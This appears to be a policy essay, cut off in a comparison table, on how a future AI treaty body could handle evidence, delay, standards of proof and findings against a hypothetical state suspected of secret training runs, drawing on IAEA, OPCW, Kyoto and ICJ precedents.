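Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state found to have exceeded its emissions limit could appeal within 45 days to the meeting of all the protocol's members, but only on the ground that the enforcement branch had denied it due process. The members could override the decision by a three-quarters majority, but the matter then went back to the branch; they could not acquit the state themselves. Croatia appealed in 2010 and withdrew the appeal the following year, so the members never ruled on it.

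The preliminary finding is the step most worth copying. It shows the state which facts and reasoning it has to rebut, before the body publicly commits itself to a conclusion that would be embarrassing to withdraw. An appeal limited to procedure is also useful because it can correct an unfair hearing without reopening every technical question.

The full procedure took about 35 weeks, which is far too long for an AI case. Replacing each week with a day would cut it to five weeks. The enforcement branch's ability to disclose all its evidence would be harder to copy. It worked mainly from emissions reports that the accused state had written itself, so it had no informants to protect.

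### The documents shown to Iran

The IAEA had sources to protect when it began to question Iran in 2005 about what became known as the "alleged studies". Documents from foreign governments described three lines of work: a uranium conversion project called Green Salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. Together, the three suggested that Iran had been working on a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence agencies had reportedly obtained much of the information from a laptop smuggled out of Iran.

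Iran could view electronic versions of documents but not keep copies. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, which followed his May 2008 report, explains that this was because the IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to hand it on. ElBaradei said it would help the investigation to release the papers that would not help anyone build a bomb, specifically mentioning those that supposedly connected the three lines of work. These connections mattered because explosives tests and missile changes can have ordinary military purposes. According to the May report, the agency's own staff had seen the connecting documents but did not possess them.

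Iran replied in writing on 14 and 23 May 2008, according to the IAEA's report to its Board that September, *Mise en œuvre de l'accord de garanties TNP* (2008). The reply included a 117-page presentation, in which Iran confirmed that some of the information was true but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. Much of the presentation was about faults in the documents' form and style. Iran also complained that it could not prove the forgery without copies of the documents, and that a full answer would expose secrets about its missiles and conventional forces.

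In a statement titled *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran argued that only a few of the pages were letters, and that none of those matched its defence ministry's official format. The rest, it said, were typed sentences that anyone could have written. Iran claimed that the United States had supplied all but one of the documents, and had withheld the originals because they would have exposed the fabrication. It also maintained that it had now given its assessment of the documents, as it had promised in a 2007 work plan with the IAEA.

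The IAEA had reasons to take the documents seriously, although Iran's claim that they were forged wasn't absurd after the forged Niger letters in the Iraq case. The documents were detailed and broadly consistent, they appeared to come from several sources at different times, and Iran accepted that parts were accurate. At meetings in Tehran in August 2008, the IAEA asked Iran to mark which parts were true and which were invented. It also asked for evidence that work on a type of fast detonator had civilian or conventional military uses, and for access to three civilian workshops named in the documents. It offered to discuss ways to protect Iran's military secrets.

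Iran acknowledged that letters and contracts involving a company called Kimia Maadan existed, and had supplied copies of some of them. The IAEA had noticed inconsistencies in Iran's supporting papers and wanted to see the originals. By mid-September Iran had not provided the information or access the agency had requested.

In his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 22 September 2008, ElBaradei (2008) called on the governments that had supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them with Iran. He also said that Iran still had to explain which parts were true and support its explanation with evidence. A leaked American diplomatic cable published by Scoop records a November briefing at which Cuba asked whether the IAEA now had permission to hand over copies, and why its latest report no longer mentioned the problem. Herman Nackaerts, an IAEA official, answered that the position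 on the documents had not changed, but that Iran had given no answers since September.

Iran's complaint that it wasn't given copies of the documents was partly justified, because it is hard to prove from an image on someone else's screen that a signature is forged. But Iran didn't need copies to open a workshop, explain its detonators or say which names and dates were correct, so the lack of them doesn't excuse its silence about facts it had already admitted. The agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Still, withholding the documents had given Iran a procedural grievance that other governments were willing to take up.

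Iran's answer also reached the public separately from the charge. The agency released its September report on the 24th. In *Communication from Iran to the IAEA* (2008), dated 1 October, Iran's Permanent Mission asked the agency to publish Iran's comments as a separate official document. Anyone who read only the report would have seen the agency's summary of the defence, but not the defence itself. An agency can easily avoid this by attaching the state's comments to its report, as the chemical weapons treaty requires.

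### Using evidence the accused can't see

The rival in Norland's case has a memo ordering a secret training run and an engineer who confirms it. If Norland sees the memo, it may work out who leaked it. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers' identities and requires members to offer them asylum, but it has no rule on how much of this kind of evidence an accused state should see. Because the technical body shares everything with the United States and China, either country could read the evidence against it if it were accused, while Norland would have no right to. Other governments would also have a good reason to withhold intelligence from the technical body, since both countries would see it.

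One remedy is to give Norland a summary that leaves out the source. The summary could state when the operator gave the order, which chips it covered and what they were to train. Norland could then answer, for example, that a cooling failure had shut down half those chips on that date. The European Court of Human Rights set a similar minimum in a 2009 case about terrorism suspects in Britain, when it found the procedure unfair to suspects who had been told only general assertions while the decisive evidence stayed secret. Sometimes even a date could reveal the source, for example if only three people attended the meeting where the order was given. The rival also chooses what goes into the summary, so someone independent has to compare it with the original evidence.

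That person could also test the evidence on Norland's behalf. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the accused but generally can't discuss that evidence with the accused. Chalmers and Wingo report that during the test ban negotiations, some states wanted an independent technical group to evaluate an accuser's evidence before the Council considered an inspection. The treaty does not require such a review.

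Independent reviewers could examine the memo's format and ask who had questioned the engineer. But they don't know Norland, so they wouldn't notice that the manager who supposedly signed the memo was on leave that week. They could partly solve this by asking for more than they need, such as three months of leave records for every manager, so that the request doesn't reveal which name they are checking. Reviewers also can't help if the rival won't show the memo to anyone.

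The remaining option is to give undisclosed evidence less weight. How much less depends on how many false reports the accused state's answer would have exposed. Suppose a rival would produce a memo like this in 80 percent of real violations, but also in 40 percent of cases where the accused had complied, because of forgery, error or malice. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so if the body already thought a violation 20 percent likely, the memo raises that to 33 percent. Now suppose Norland sees the memo, and that an innocent state could discredit three-quarters of false memos but a guilty state could never discredit a true one. The body would then be left with an undiscredited memo in 80 percent of real violations but only 10 percent of cases where the accused had complied. The likelihood ratio for such a memo is 8, which raises the probability of a violation from 20 percent to 67 percent.

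The figures are invented, and a clever guilty state would sometimes discredit a true memo. But disclosure can help an honest accuser as well as the accused, because evidence is stronger when the accused has answered it and failed to discredit it. A government that refuses both disclosure and independent review should expect its evidence to be given little weight in a finding. But if that evidence leads inspectors to a site, they can show Norland whatever they find there.

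### Preventing delay

Hearing the accused state's answer can give it time to continue the disputed activity. When Iran and the IAEA agreed their work plan in August 2007, the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Plan for Nuclear Compliance* (2007) estimated that the timetable might allow Iran up to eight more months of installing and running centrifuges. A year later, according to the IAEA, Iran was operating its first unit of about 3,000 centrifuges, was installing four more units, and had produced about 480 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. IAEA inspectors were monitoring all of this, but the delay still let Iran continue work that the Security Council had ordered it to suspend.

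Norland could use a delay to finish a training run and to destroy the evidence of an earlier one. Negotiators of the test ban treaty also worried about delay, because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly. Israel, India and Pakistan wanted to require clarification before the Council considered an inspection. Other states feared that inspectors would then arrive too late, and some proposed seeking clarification while the Council considered the inspection. The final text makes this possible, since the Council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection, and a request for clarification through the Council also takes up to 96 hours.

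An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors prepare a visit while Norland writes its answer. They would have to secure the logs before the notice goes out and also record what leaves the site. The MIRI draft's searches of people and vehicles are suited to finding stolen chips, but a model can be sent out over a cable. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about two minutes. Inspectors who start monitoring the network only after the notice arrives would probably be too late to record the transfer.

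If inspectors have a memo about 14 March, they should first ask Norland for a full account of that month, and only then disclose the specific allegation and give Norland time to respond. If they mention the memo at the start, a guilty operator can invent a story to fit that date. The only disadvantage for an honest operator is a delay of a few days.

A missed deadline should not stop the case. Under the Kyoto rule, a state that ignored a preliminary finding lost its chance to change it, so it could not delay the case by staying silent. A treaty with such a rule should allow an extension for a real obstacle, such as a fire or a failed server, but only while the state keeps its records intact and the site open.

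### Automatic triggers

This process assumes that someone is willing to open the case. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, argues that an AI treaty shouldn't depend on this, because governments have historically not requested challenge inspections of violators backed by a great power. It proposes a global network to monitor sources such as power grids, chip exports and cloud use. An anomaly in computing use would automatically start the challenge procedure, without any state having to make an accusation.

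Their explanation for the lack of challenge inspections is probably incomplete. No state has requested one under the chemical weapons treaty, even against a state without a powerful patron. Governments may also fear exposing their intelligence, finding nothing, or facing a retaliatory request like the one Russia sent to Germany. An automatic trigger would help with these fears too, and it would make disclosure much easier because Norland could see the complete meter reading and the rule it triggered. The review teams under the Kyoto Protocol are a partial precedent, although experts rather than an alarm decided which problems to refer.

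The difficulty is false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers. The best rule tested on the simulated site meter described earlier produced three false alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, a country with 100 monitored data centres, all compliant, would have about 55 false alarms a year. If each one led to a challenge inspection, the country would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 20 in less than five months, and inspectors could not make another until the following year. A state that wanted to cheat could set off alarms on purpose to use up the limit.

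An alarm should therefore trigger a request for an explanation and an order to preserve records, followed by an inspection only if the state's answer is inadequate. The request would be routine, so receiving one would carry little stigma. But an alarm can sound only where the network has data. If Norland had hidden 200 chips in a warehouse whose power use looked ordinary, no alarm would sound, and the case would still depend on an informant or a government willing to report it.

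## How strong the proof must be and who must supply it

Once Norland has answered the charge and inspectors have tested its answer, the treaty organisation must decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a finding of breach. International bodies and treaty drafters have used at least four standards of proof for such decisions. All four are expressed in words rather than percentages, and specialists disagree about which one is normal.

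### Four standards of proof

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the weakest standard. It would let a member take Protective Actions, including military strikes, on "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. The wording is almost the same for a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information", and the draft defines neither phrase. "Credible" usually means only that a sensible person could believe something. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies used the word for Curveball, an informant whose claims about Iraqi mobile biological weapons labs turned out to be false.

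The draft does restrict force in other ways. An attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and a state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. These conditions limit what a state may do once it believes an accusation, but they don't make the accusation any more likely to be true.

Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, need "reasonable grounds" to believe that something happened, meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. In a report on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine there on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name. The team assessed 53 witness statements,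 data from 13 samples and more than 15,600 files. It also used chemical tests to check whether someone could have staged the scene.

That is far more evidence than "reasonable grounds" seems to require. Readers can tell from the phrase that the investigators met a minimum, but not by how much they exceeded it. A treaty body should therefore describe how strong its evidence is as well as name the standard. The OPCW team establishes facts but has no authority to find Syria in non-compliance. The organisation's member governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach.

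Under the balance of probabilities, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) calls this the usual standard in international fact-finding, but the OPCW report says international fact-finding bodies have consistently adopted "reasonable grounds". If an AI treaty left the standard of proof to custom, the accusing state and the accused state could each cite the standard that suited them.

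The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, applies the strictest of the four standards to exceptionally grave charges. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence. It did the same in a later case between Croatia and Serbia, according to *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023). In the Bosnian case, the court ruled in 2007 that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre (Amos, *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, 2026). For the failure to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, so it applied different standards to different charges in the same case.

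A demand for conclusive proof could protect any state that controls the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the 1949 Corfu Channel case. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing dozens of sailors, and Britain could not search Albania for proof of who was responsible. The court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because Albania controlled the waters. But it let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the facts together pointed to one conclusion and left no reasonable doubt.

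Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts who tested the view from the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court inferred that Albania had known about the minefield and held it responsible for not warning ships. It rejected Britain's more serious allegation, that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, because the evidence was too weak.

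A similar case against Norland could rest on indirect evidence. Frequent power readings that show the pattern of a training run, a large purchase of storage and a set of missing logs might together leave only one plausible explanation, even if each has an innocent one. This evidence might also prove that Norland's government knew about a secret run without proving that the government ordered it. Norland would then be in breach only if the treaty separately required states to prevent or report such runs.

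On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. The judges also considered how much weight to give Myanmar's failure to cooperate. Lawyers are still debating whether the court made genocidal intent easier to prove than in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the subject of EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). Cohen and Shany argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The judges split nine to six. The case took seven years, and an AI treaty body couldn't spend that long on a training run that took three days.

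### What counts as non-compliance at the IAEA

The IAEA has no agreed standard of proof and no agreed definition of non-compliance. Carlson would reserve the term for a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. The GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by a group of arms control specialists, uses it for any failure to meet a treaty obligation, but adds that not all violations deserve equal treatment. A form filed a week late would be non-compliance under the study's definition but not under Carlson's.

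The Board of Governors has not settled the question in practice. South Korea and Egypt both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board took the failures seriously but did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson wants the agency and its members to reach a common understanding. Findlay doubts that a careful definition would help, because people would still disagree about how to apply it to ambiguous cases. He wants the Board to keep its flexibility.

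Findlay is probably right that no definition can settle what ambiguous evidence means. But an AI treaty could still list which duties are essential, such as declaring large clusters and staying below the training limit. Norland would then know before any dispute whether a missing form could put it in breach, and the Council would find it harder to treat a friend's missing form more leniently than a rival's.

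### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. In April 2008 American officials announced that the original building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. They had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

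The IAEA received this information only after the bombing, so its inspectors never saw the building. They visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria said that the building had been a non-nuclear military site and that the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered the missile explanation unlikely. Syria did not let inspectors return and refused them access to three other places that might have been connected with the building.

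The Director General reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency based this conclusion on the building's size and layout, its supply of cooling water, the uranium particles and information from governments. On 9 June the Board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported the resolution, but it passed because the Board's voting rules don't count abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

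Opponents objected to condemning a state on a best assessment rather than an established fact. They also argued that a destroyed building no longer threatened anyone, and shortly before the vote Syria had promised to cooperate. Supporters replied that Syria had had three years to explain itself. If the Board had insisted on certainty, a state could have avoided any finding by bulldozing the site and keeping inspectors out.

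The supporters had the better argument, mainly because the Board found that Syria had built a reactor without declaring it or supplying its design, and did not find that Syria was making a bomb. Under the balance of probabilities, "very likely" is clearly enough to support the finding about the reactor. It would have been much too weak to support a finding that Syria was making a bomb, because even a proven reactor left open what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

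The IAEA gave no percentage for "very likely", so it is unclear how far the phrase exceeds that standard. The UN's climate scientists use the phrase for a probability of at least 90 percent, while American intelligence agencies use it for 80 to 95 percent. A treaty body could avoid this uncertainty by publishing its own scale before it has a case to decide.

The cleared site was weaker evidence than Syria's refusal to open the three other places. An army that had lost a secret missile workshop might also have removed the remains before foreign inspectors arrived. But by the time the Board judged the case, Syria had had years to prepare the other places for a limited visit that protected military secrets. In 2025 the IAEA reported that samples from one of them contained processed uranium, which supports the 2011 assessment but doesn't prove what the bombed building was.

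### Acting when inspectors cannot verify

The Board could find against Syria because the agency had reached a conclusion about the building. Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement covers cases where inspectors can't reach one. The Board may report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that all the material it should be checking has stayed out of weapons. The Board doesn't have to find that the state diverted anything.

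Suppose 10 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a plant and the operator can't explain why. To prove diversion, inspectors would have to trace the plutonium to a weapons workshop. Under Article 19, they would only need to show that they had tried to account for it and could not. The governments that negotiated the model agreement in the early 1970s chose this wording because they thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. The safeguards specialist Andreas Persbo explained in Ford's published exchange on Iran that this is also why inspectors look for material diverted to "purposes unknown".

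Article 19 protects the accused state by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply whatever reassurance is missing. Carlson adds that the Board cannot assume a weapons purpose whenever the purpose is unknown. In his view, it needs enough evidence to conclude that diversion is more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation first.

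Carlson's requirement is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 19. If the Board must think diversion more likely than not, it could simply find diversion on the balance of probabilities. The negotiating history he quotes describes the article as a way for the Board to act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". On that reading, a state can come before the Security Council even though nobody has decided that it broke its agreement. The Board has since used the article against Iran without resolving the ambiguity.

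Inability to verify also can't be enough by itself. In 2012, in a later round of the same exchange, Persbo pointed out that the IAEA could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in more than 50 countries besides Iran. Most of them were under no particular suspicion. A sensible reading of Article 19 therefore requires both a specific reason for concern, such as the missing plutonium, and a failure by the state to resolve it.

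### Proving that something is absent

Iraq had a heavier burden than Article 19 would have imposed. Security Council resolution 1441 required it to submit a full and accurate declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further material breach. Iraq therefore had to show that it had disarmed, even if inspectors could not show that it was armed.

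This was a reasonable starting point, given Iraq's history of hiding weapons. But Iraq had destroyed its stocks in secret, so in 2002 it could not have written a declaration that was both true and complete enough to satisfy the inspectors. In February 2003, Hans Blix warned the Security Council against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he could not rule it out.

Syria's case shows why inspectors can't simply disregard an incomplete declaration. Syria agreed in 2013 to declare and hand over its chemical weapons, but for years afterwards OPCW staff reported that they could not consider its declaration accurate and complete. After a change of government, a team searching with Syria's permission found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Even the new government's ambassador told Arms Control Today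 that he does not expect ever to produce a "100-percent accurate declaration" (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

Iraq's account of its weapons had gaps because Iraq had secretly destroyed the weapons, and Syria's had gaps because Syria had kept some. Inspectors who had only the two incomplete accounts could not have told which country was armed. In both cases, the gaps justified further inspection but not a conclusion.

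An AI treaty should therefore require a state to prove only what it realistically can. Norland can reasonably be expected to account for its 4,000 declared chips, since the treaty requires it to keep the records and lets inspectors install the meters. It can't prove that no warehouse in the country holds other chips. If a rival claims that Norland has a secret site, the rival or the inspectors should have to produce evidence pointing to a specific location, which Norland must then open to inspectors.

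Once inspectors find an undeclared cluster, it makes sense to shift part of the burden of proof to the state. Carlson does this for undeclared nuclear material, presuming that the failure to declare it may be part of a plan to divert it. The state can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its regulator was badly trained. Norland might show that a university had bought 20 chips without telling the ministry. That explanation would be much harder to accept if the chips turned up in a locked military bunker with their serial numbers removed.

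### Joyner, Ford and Dupont on Iran

This division of the burden assumes that inspectors may look for undeclared material. The law professor Daniel Joyner disputed that assumption in the case of Iran. In August 2012 the IAEA's Director General had reported that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, but that the agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. In Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*, Joyner argued that the agency had the authority to make only the first judgement. Since Iran passed that test, he considered it fully compliant.

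Joyner relied partly on the text of the safeguards agreement. Article 2 requires the agency to apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and under the agreement's detailed terms, a state declares material and inspectors check the declaration. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. Joyner asked why the protocol would have been needed if the agency already had that power. Iran had signed the protocol but never ratified it.

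Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, defended the agency in *IAEA Legal Standards* (2012). He pointed out that Article 2 covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, not all material that Iran chooses to declare. He argued that, on Joyner's reading, Iran would have complied even while it was secretly separating plutonium, and could have escaped inspection of its enrichment plants by deleting them from its declaration. Ford answered the question about the protocol by saying that the agency had always had a duty to consider whether declarations were complete, but had lacked the access to do it well.

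Ford's reading fits the text better. Article 19 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material a state has wrongly failed to declare. The agency also acted on undeclared material in Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, before the protocol existed. Joyner accepted that the agency had properly found Iran in non-compliance over its earlier failures to declare. He could still argue that a state must declare everything but the agency may not look for omissions. That rule would make little sense for an inspection system, because omissions would come to light only by accident or through foreign intelligence.

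Some of Joyner's criticism is still sound. The IAEA claimed that its Board had confirmed the wider reading, and cited the minutes of a 1995 meeting. Joyner checked them and found a summary by the chairman, objections from several governments and no vote. More importantly, part of the agency's uncertainty about Iran came from lacking access that Iran had never agreed to give under the protocol. The Security Council had separately demanded more cooperation, and the law professor Barry Kellman thought this was enough to extend the agency's authority over Iran. Joyner replied that the Council could bind Iran but couldn't rewrite the agency's powers. Coffey (2016), in *Let's Get Into the Legalities*, also concluded that the agency and the Council had repeatedly exceeded their powers.

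An AI treaty could prevent much of this dispute with one sentence stating that inspectors may check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. It would also have to give inspectors the access to do so. If members agree only to inspections of declared data centres, the body will never be able to rule out hidden ones, and it would be unfair to count that against Norland.

The lawyer Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont challenged the earlier finding against Iran, which the Board made in September 2005 over failures to report nuclear material and facilities. In DIPublico's *Iran’s (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited*, he argued that non-compliance requires diversion to weapons, or at least strong evidence of it, because preventing diversion is the agreement's only purpose. The agreement's text contradicts him, because Article 19 applies when the agency can't rule out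 diversion, which requires less proof than strong evidence that it took place. The Board's leniency towards South Korea and Egypt helps him more, since it suggests that the Board was free to treat reporting failures as less than non-compliance.

Dupont also objected that the IAEA, as a party to the safeguards agreement, can't rule with authority that the other party has broken it. He thought only a court or arbitral tribunal could. An organisation that judges its own contract does have a conflict of interest. But Iran accepted the arrangement, and its agreement sends most disputes to arbitration while specifically excluding the Board's findings under Article 19. This answers the objection about authority, though it leaves an accused state with no independent tribunal to correct a mistake.

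His last argument was that an accusation as grave as making nuclear weapons needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the IAEA's 2011 assessment that its documents about Iranian weapons work were credible overall did not meet that standard. The argument is strong for accusations of weapons work, given the forged letters from Niger. It is much weaker against the 2005 finding, which concerned unreported material that inspectors could measure and missing reports that they could count. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for every finding would also make Article 19 almost useless, because it was written for cases where such proof is unavailable.

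### Matching the standard to the consequence

Dupont's argument and the Syrian vote both suggest that a treaty shouldn't use the same standard of proof for every measure. An organisation could require stronger proof for harsher measures, which follows from weighing the harm each kind of error would do. The table gives one version, with examples of the evidence that might be needed against Norland.

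| Decision | Standard | Example from Norland |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation and preserve records | An anomaly that inspectors can describe | The flat power record |
| Inspect further | Reasonable grounds | Two days without job logs, which Norland's answer has not explained |
| Find an unreported training run and add monitoring | More likely than not | A training rhythm on a fast meter during those two days |
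| Impose sanctions or remove chips | High certainty | The rhythm, plus a saved copy of the new model that inspectors have authenticated |
| Use force | Fully conclusive | Proof of a banned run that is still going on and that milder measures cannot stop |

Such a scale lets inspectors act early on weak evidence without overstating it. The MIRI draft has no equivalent. Once its Council "determines" a violation, the same determination can support anything from extra monitoring to a recommendation of Protective Actions.

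The International Court of Justice provides a partial precedent. It requires more proof for graver allegations, as Bills describes in a thesis on the court's practice, but it considers the gravity of the charge rather than the penalty. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists other criteria that scholars think influence the court's choice of standard, including the stage of the proceedings and the legal rule at issue. A charge can do harm even without a penalty. If the treaty body announced that Norland was secretly building superintelligence, rivals might attack Norland regardless of what the body recommended. The treaty should therefore use the stricter of two standards, one set by the charge and the other by the proposed response.

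The body can't control what governments do with its findings. A finding that Norland more likely than not failed to report a run is enough for extra monitoring, but a rival could cite the same finding as grounds for an air strike. The body can make this harder by stating in each finding which standard the evidence met and which measures it supports. Before any harsher measure, it should make a new decision on the evidence available then. None of this would stop a government determined to act alone, since Israel destroyed the Syrian building almost four years before the Board reached any finding.

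People who fear superintelligence most may reject the scale itself. MIRI regards superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every state. On that view, the scale requires the strongest proof for the measure that may be needed most urgently.

The strict standard for force is still worth keeping in practice, because inspectors can usually stop a suspicious run by having the chips switched off. That requires much less proof, since the chips can be switched on again if the suspicion was wrong. Force would matter mainly where a state refuses to switch them off or hides the site. The refusal would itself be evidence, and would be easier to prove than the purpose of the training.

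### "Violation" and "unable to verify" in an AI treaty

An AI treaty should give different names and consequences to a finding that a state violated the treaty and a finding that inspectors cannot verify compliance. The second finding is weaker because it concerns what the inspectors know rather than what the state did, but governments will be tempted to treat it as an accusation.

The gap between the threshold for verifying compliance and the threshold for finding a violation can be wide. Suppose the treaty body calls a site verified if the probability of a violation is below 2 percent, and finds a violation if it is above 80 percent. It would then report "unable to verify" for both a site at 5 percent and a site at 75 percent. The first probably needs a better meter, while the second needs an urgent inspection. The body should therefore report its estimate, or at least a range, alongside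 the label.

The body should also report why it could not verify compliance. If Norland wrongly kept inspectors out of a room, the body can find a violation on that ground alone. If a disk failure destroyed the logs, Norland may have broken its duty to keep backups, but the loss gives inspectors little evidence about secret training. If inspectors chose a meter too slow to detect the training rhythm, they are at fault.

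In March's case, reruns have confirmed the document backlog for four of the six days, and there are no job logs for the other two. The body could properly find that it cannot verify what the chips did on those two days. If the treaty requires complete logs, the body could also find that Norland violated that duty. It could find that Norland trained an unreported model only if further evidence made this more likely than not.

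If verification is not possible, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch off the chips, and inspectors or monitoring equipment must confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that current monitoring technology probably has security holes, so some sites might need permanent on-site inspectors or have to shut down until the technology improves. An operator could therefore lose the use of its chips because reliable monitoring technology does not yet exist.

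That would be expensive for a compliant state. At the 2025 price given earlier, Norland's 4,000 chips cost about $125 million. If they lose their value evenly over four years, Norland loses about $2.6 million for each month they sit idle, not counting lost customers. The cost may be acceptable for a few weeks while inspectors install better equipment, but a rival could keep Norland's site closed by making repeated accusations.

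Norland may be unable to recover the lost logs, so it needs another way to get its chips back. The order to switch off should end once inspectors can monitor the site's current work, even if they never learn what happened on those two days in March. The body can leave that question open in its records and return to it if a saved model or a witness turns up.

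## Who makes the finding: inspectors, director or governments

Someone has to judge whether the evidence about Norland meets the treaty's standard of proof. The inspectors know the evidence best, but they depend on governments for money and access. Governments have the authority to act on a finding, though some will be Norland's allies, rivals or customers.

### How a case reaches the Board

Under the IAEA Statute, a finding passes from inspectors to the Director General and then to the Board of Governors. In practice, as Findlay describes, officials can settle or drop a case at several points before the Board hears of it. Inspectors and analysts report to the head of the safeguards department, a deputy director general whose post the Statute doesn't mention. If the department can't resolve a problem with the state, its head takes it to the Director General, who may raise it privately with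 an ambassador or a minister. Some filtering is unavoidable because the Director General receives a list of discrepancies and anomalies every month, and most have minor technical causes such as broken equipment.

But filtering can also keep a real violation from being reported. When inspectors first compared North Korea's declaration with their own results, the difference was 60 grams of nuclear material, and the agency did not count anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, then an inspector, thought the Director General should know anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. The staff debated at length before telling the Director General. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, but the case might have stalled if the staff had applied the threshold.

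The Director General also influences what governments read. Mohamed ElBaradei asked the safeguards department for early drafts of its reports and revised their language. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Findlay that ElBaradei never changed a report substantially, but made the department justify its recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until the facts were clearer. Heinonen objected that waiting gave a guilty state time to fix the problem before inspectors came back. Both accounts may well be accurate, since waiting for clearer facts prevents weak accusations but also delays well-supported ones.

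### Avoiding the word "non-compliance"

Until 2003, Directors General used the word "non-compliance" when they reported a violation to the Board. Then the agency had to report on years of undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The United States wanted the report to use the word because it expected this to oblige the Board to send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. According to Findlay's account for the Arms Control Association, Director General ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who concluded that he could choose whether to use the word, and that "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing. He wrote "breaches" instead, and the Secretariat avoided "non-compliance" in every later case that Findlay examined.

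Findlay sees good reasons for this caution. The evidence may justify a report but not an outright accusation, and the Secretariat would lose credibility if it accused a state and the Board disagreed. A state may also cooperate sooner if the agency doesn't accuse it. Egypt backed down in a later dispute when ElBaradei merely threatened to go to the Board. And once the Secretariat makes an accusation, the Board may feel obliged to agree and involve the Security Council, which usually gives the Secretariat more work without more money.

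But the same caution gives a state time to destroy evidence or wait for the agency to lose interest, as Findlay thinks Iran and Syria did. An organisation's wish to keep control of a case is also a poor reason to soften a report. By Findlay's count, North Korea's was the only major violation the Secretariat had detected by itself, so it had all the more reason not to play down the evidence it did have. On balance he approves of the change, because it makes governments take responsibility for the accusation.

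His conclusion is reasonable as long as the substitute wording is clear. In its 2011 report on Syria, the agency did not use "non-compliance" or any synonym, but it stated that the bombed building was very likely a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. Governments could see the alleged fact, the agency's confidence in it and the obligation that applied. ElBaradei's phrase about Egypt, "a matter of concern", conveys none of these. Inspectors writing about Norland could similarly avoid declaring a breach but state that an unreported two-day training run would violate the duty to report, if the Council accepts that the run took place.

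### Eight cases compared

Findlay compares the language and outcome of the eight cases that the Secretariat had brought to the Board by 2015. The years in the table show when the Board responded.

| State | Director General's wording | Board's response | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Non-compliance | Finding, by resolution | Council was already dealing with Iraq |
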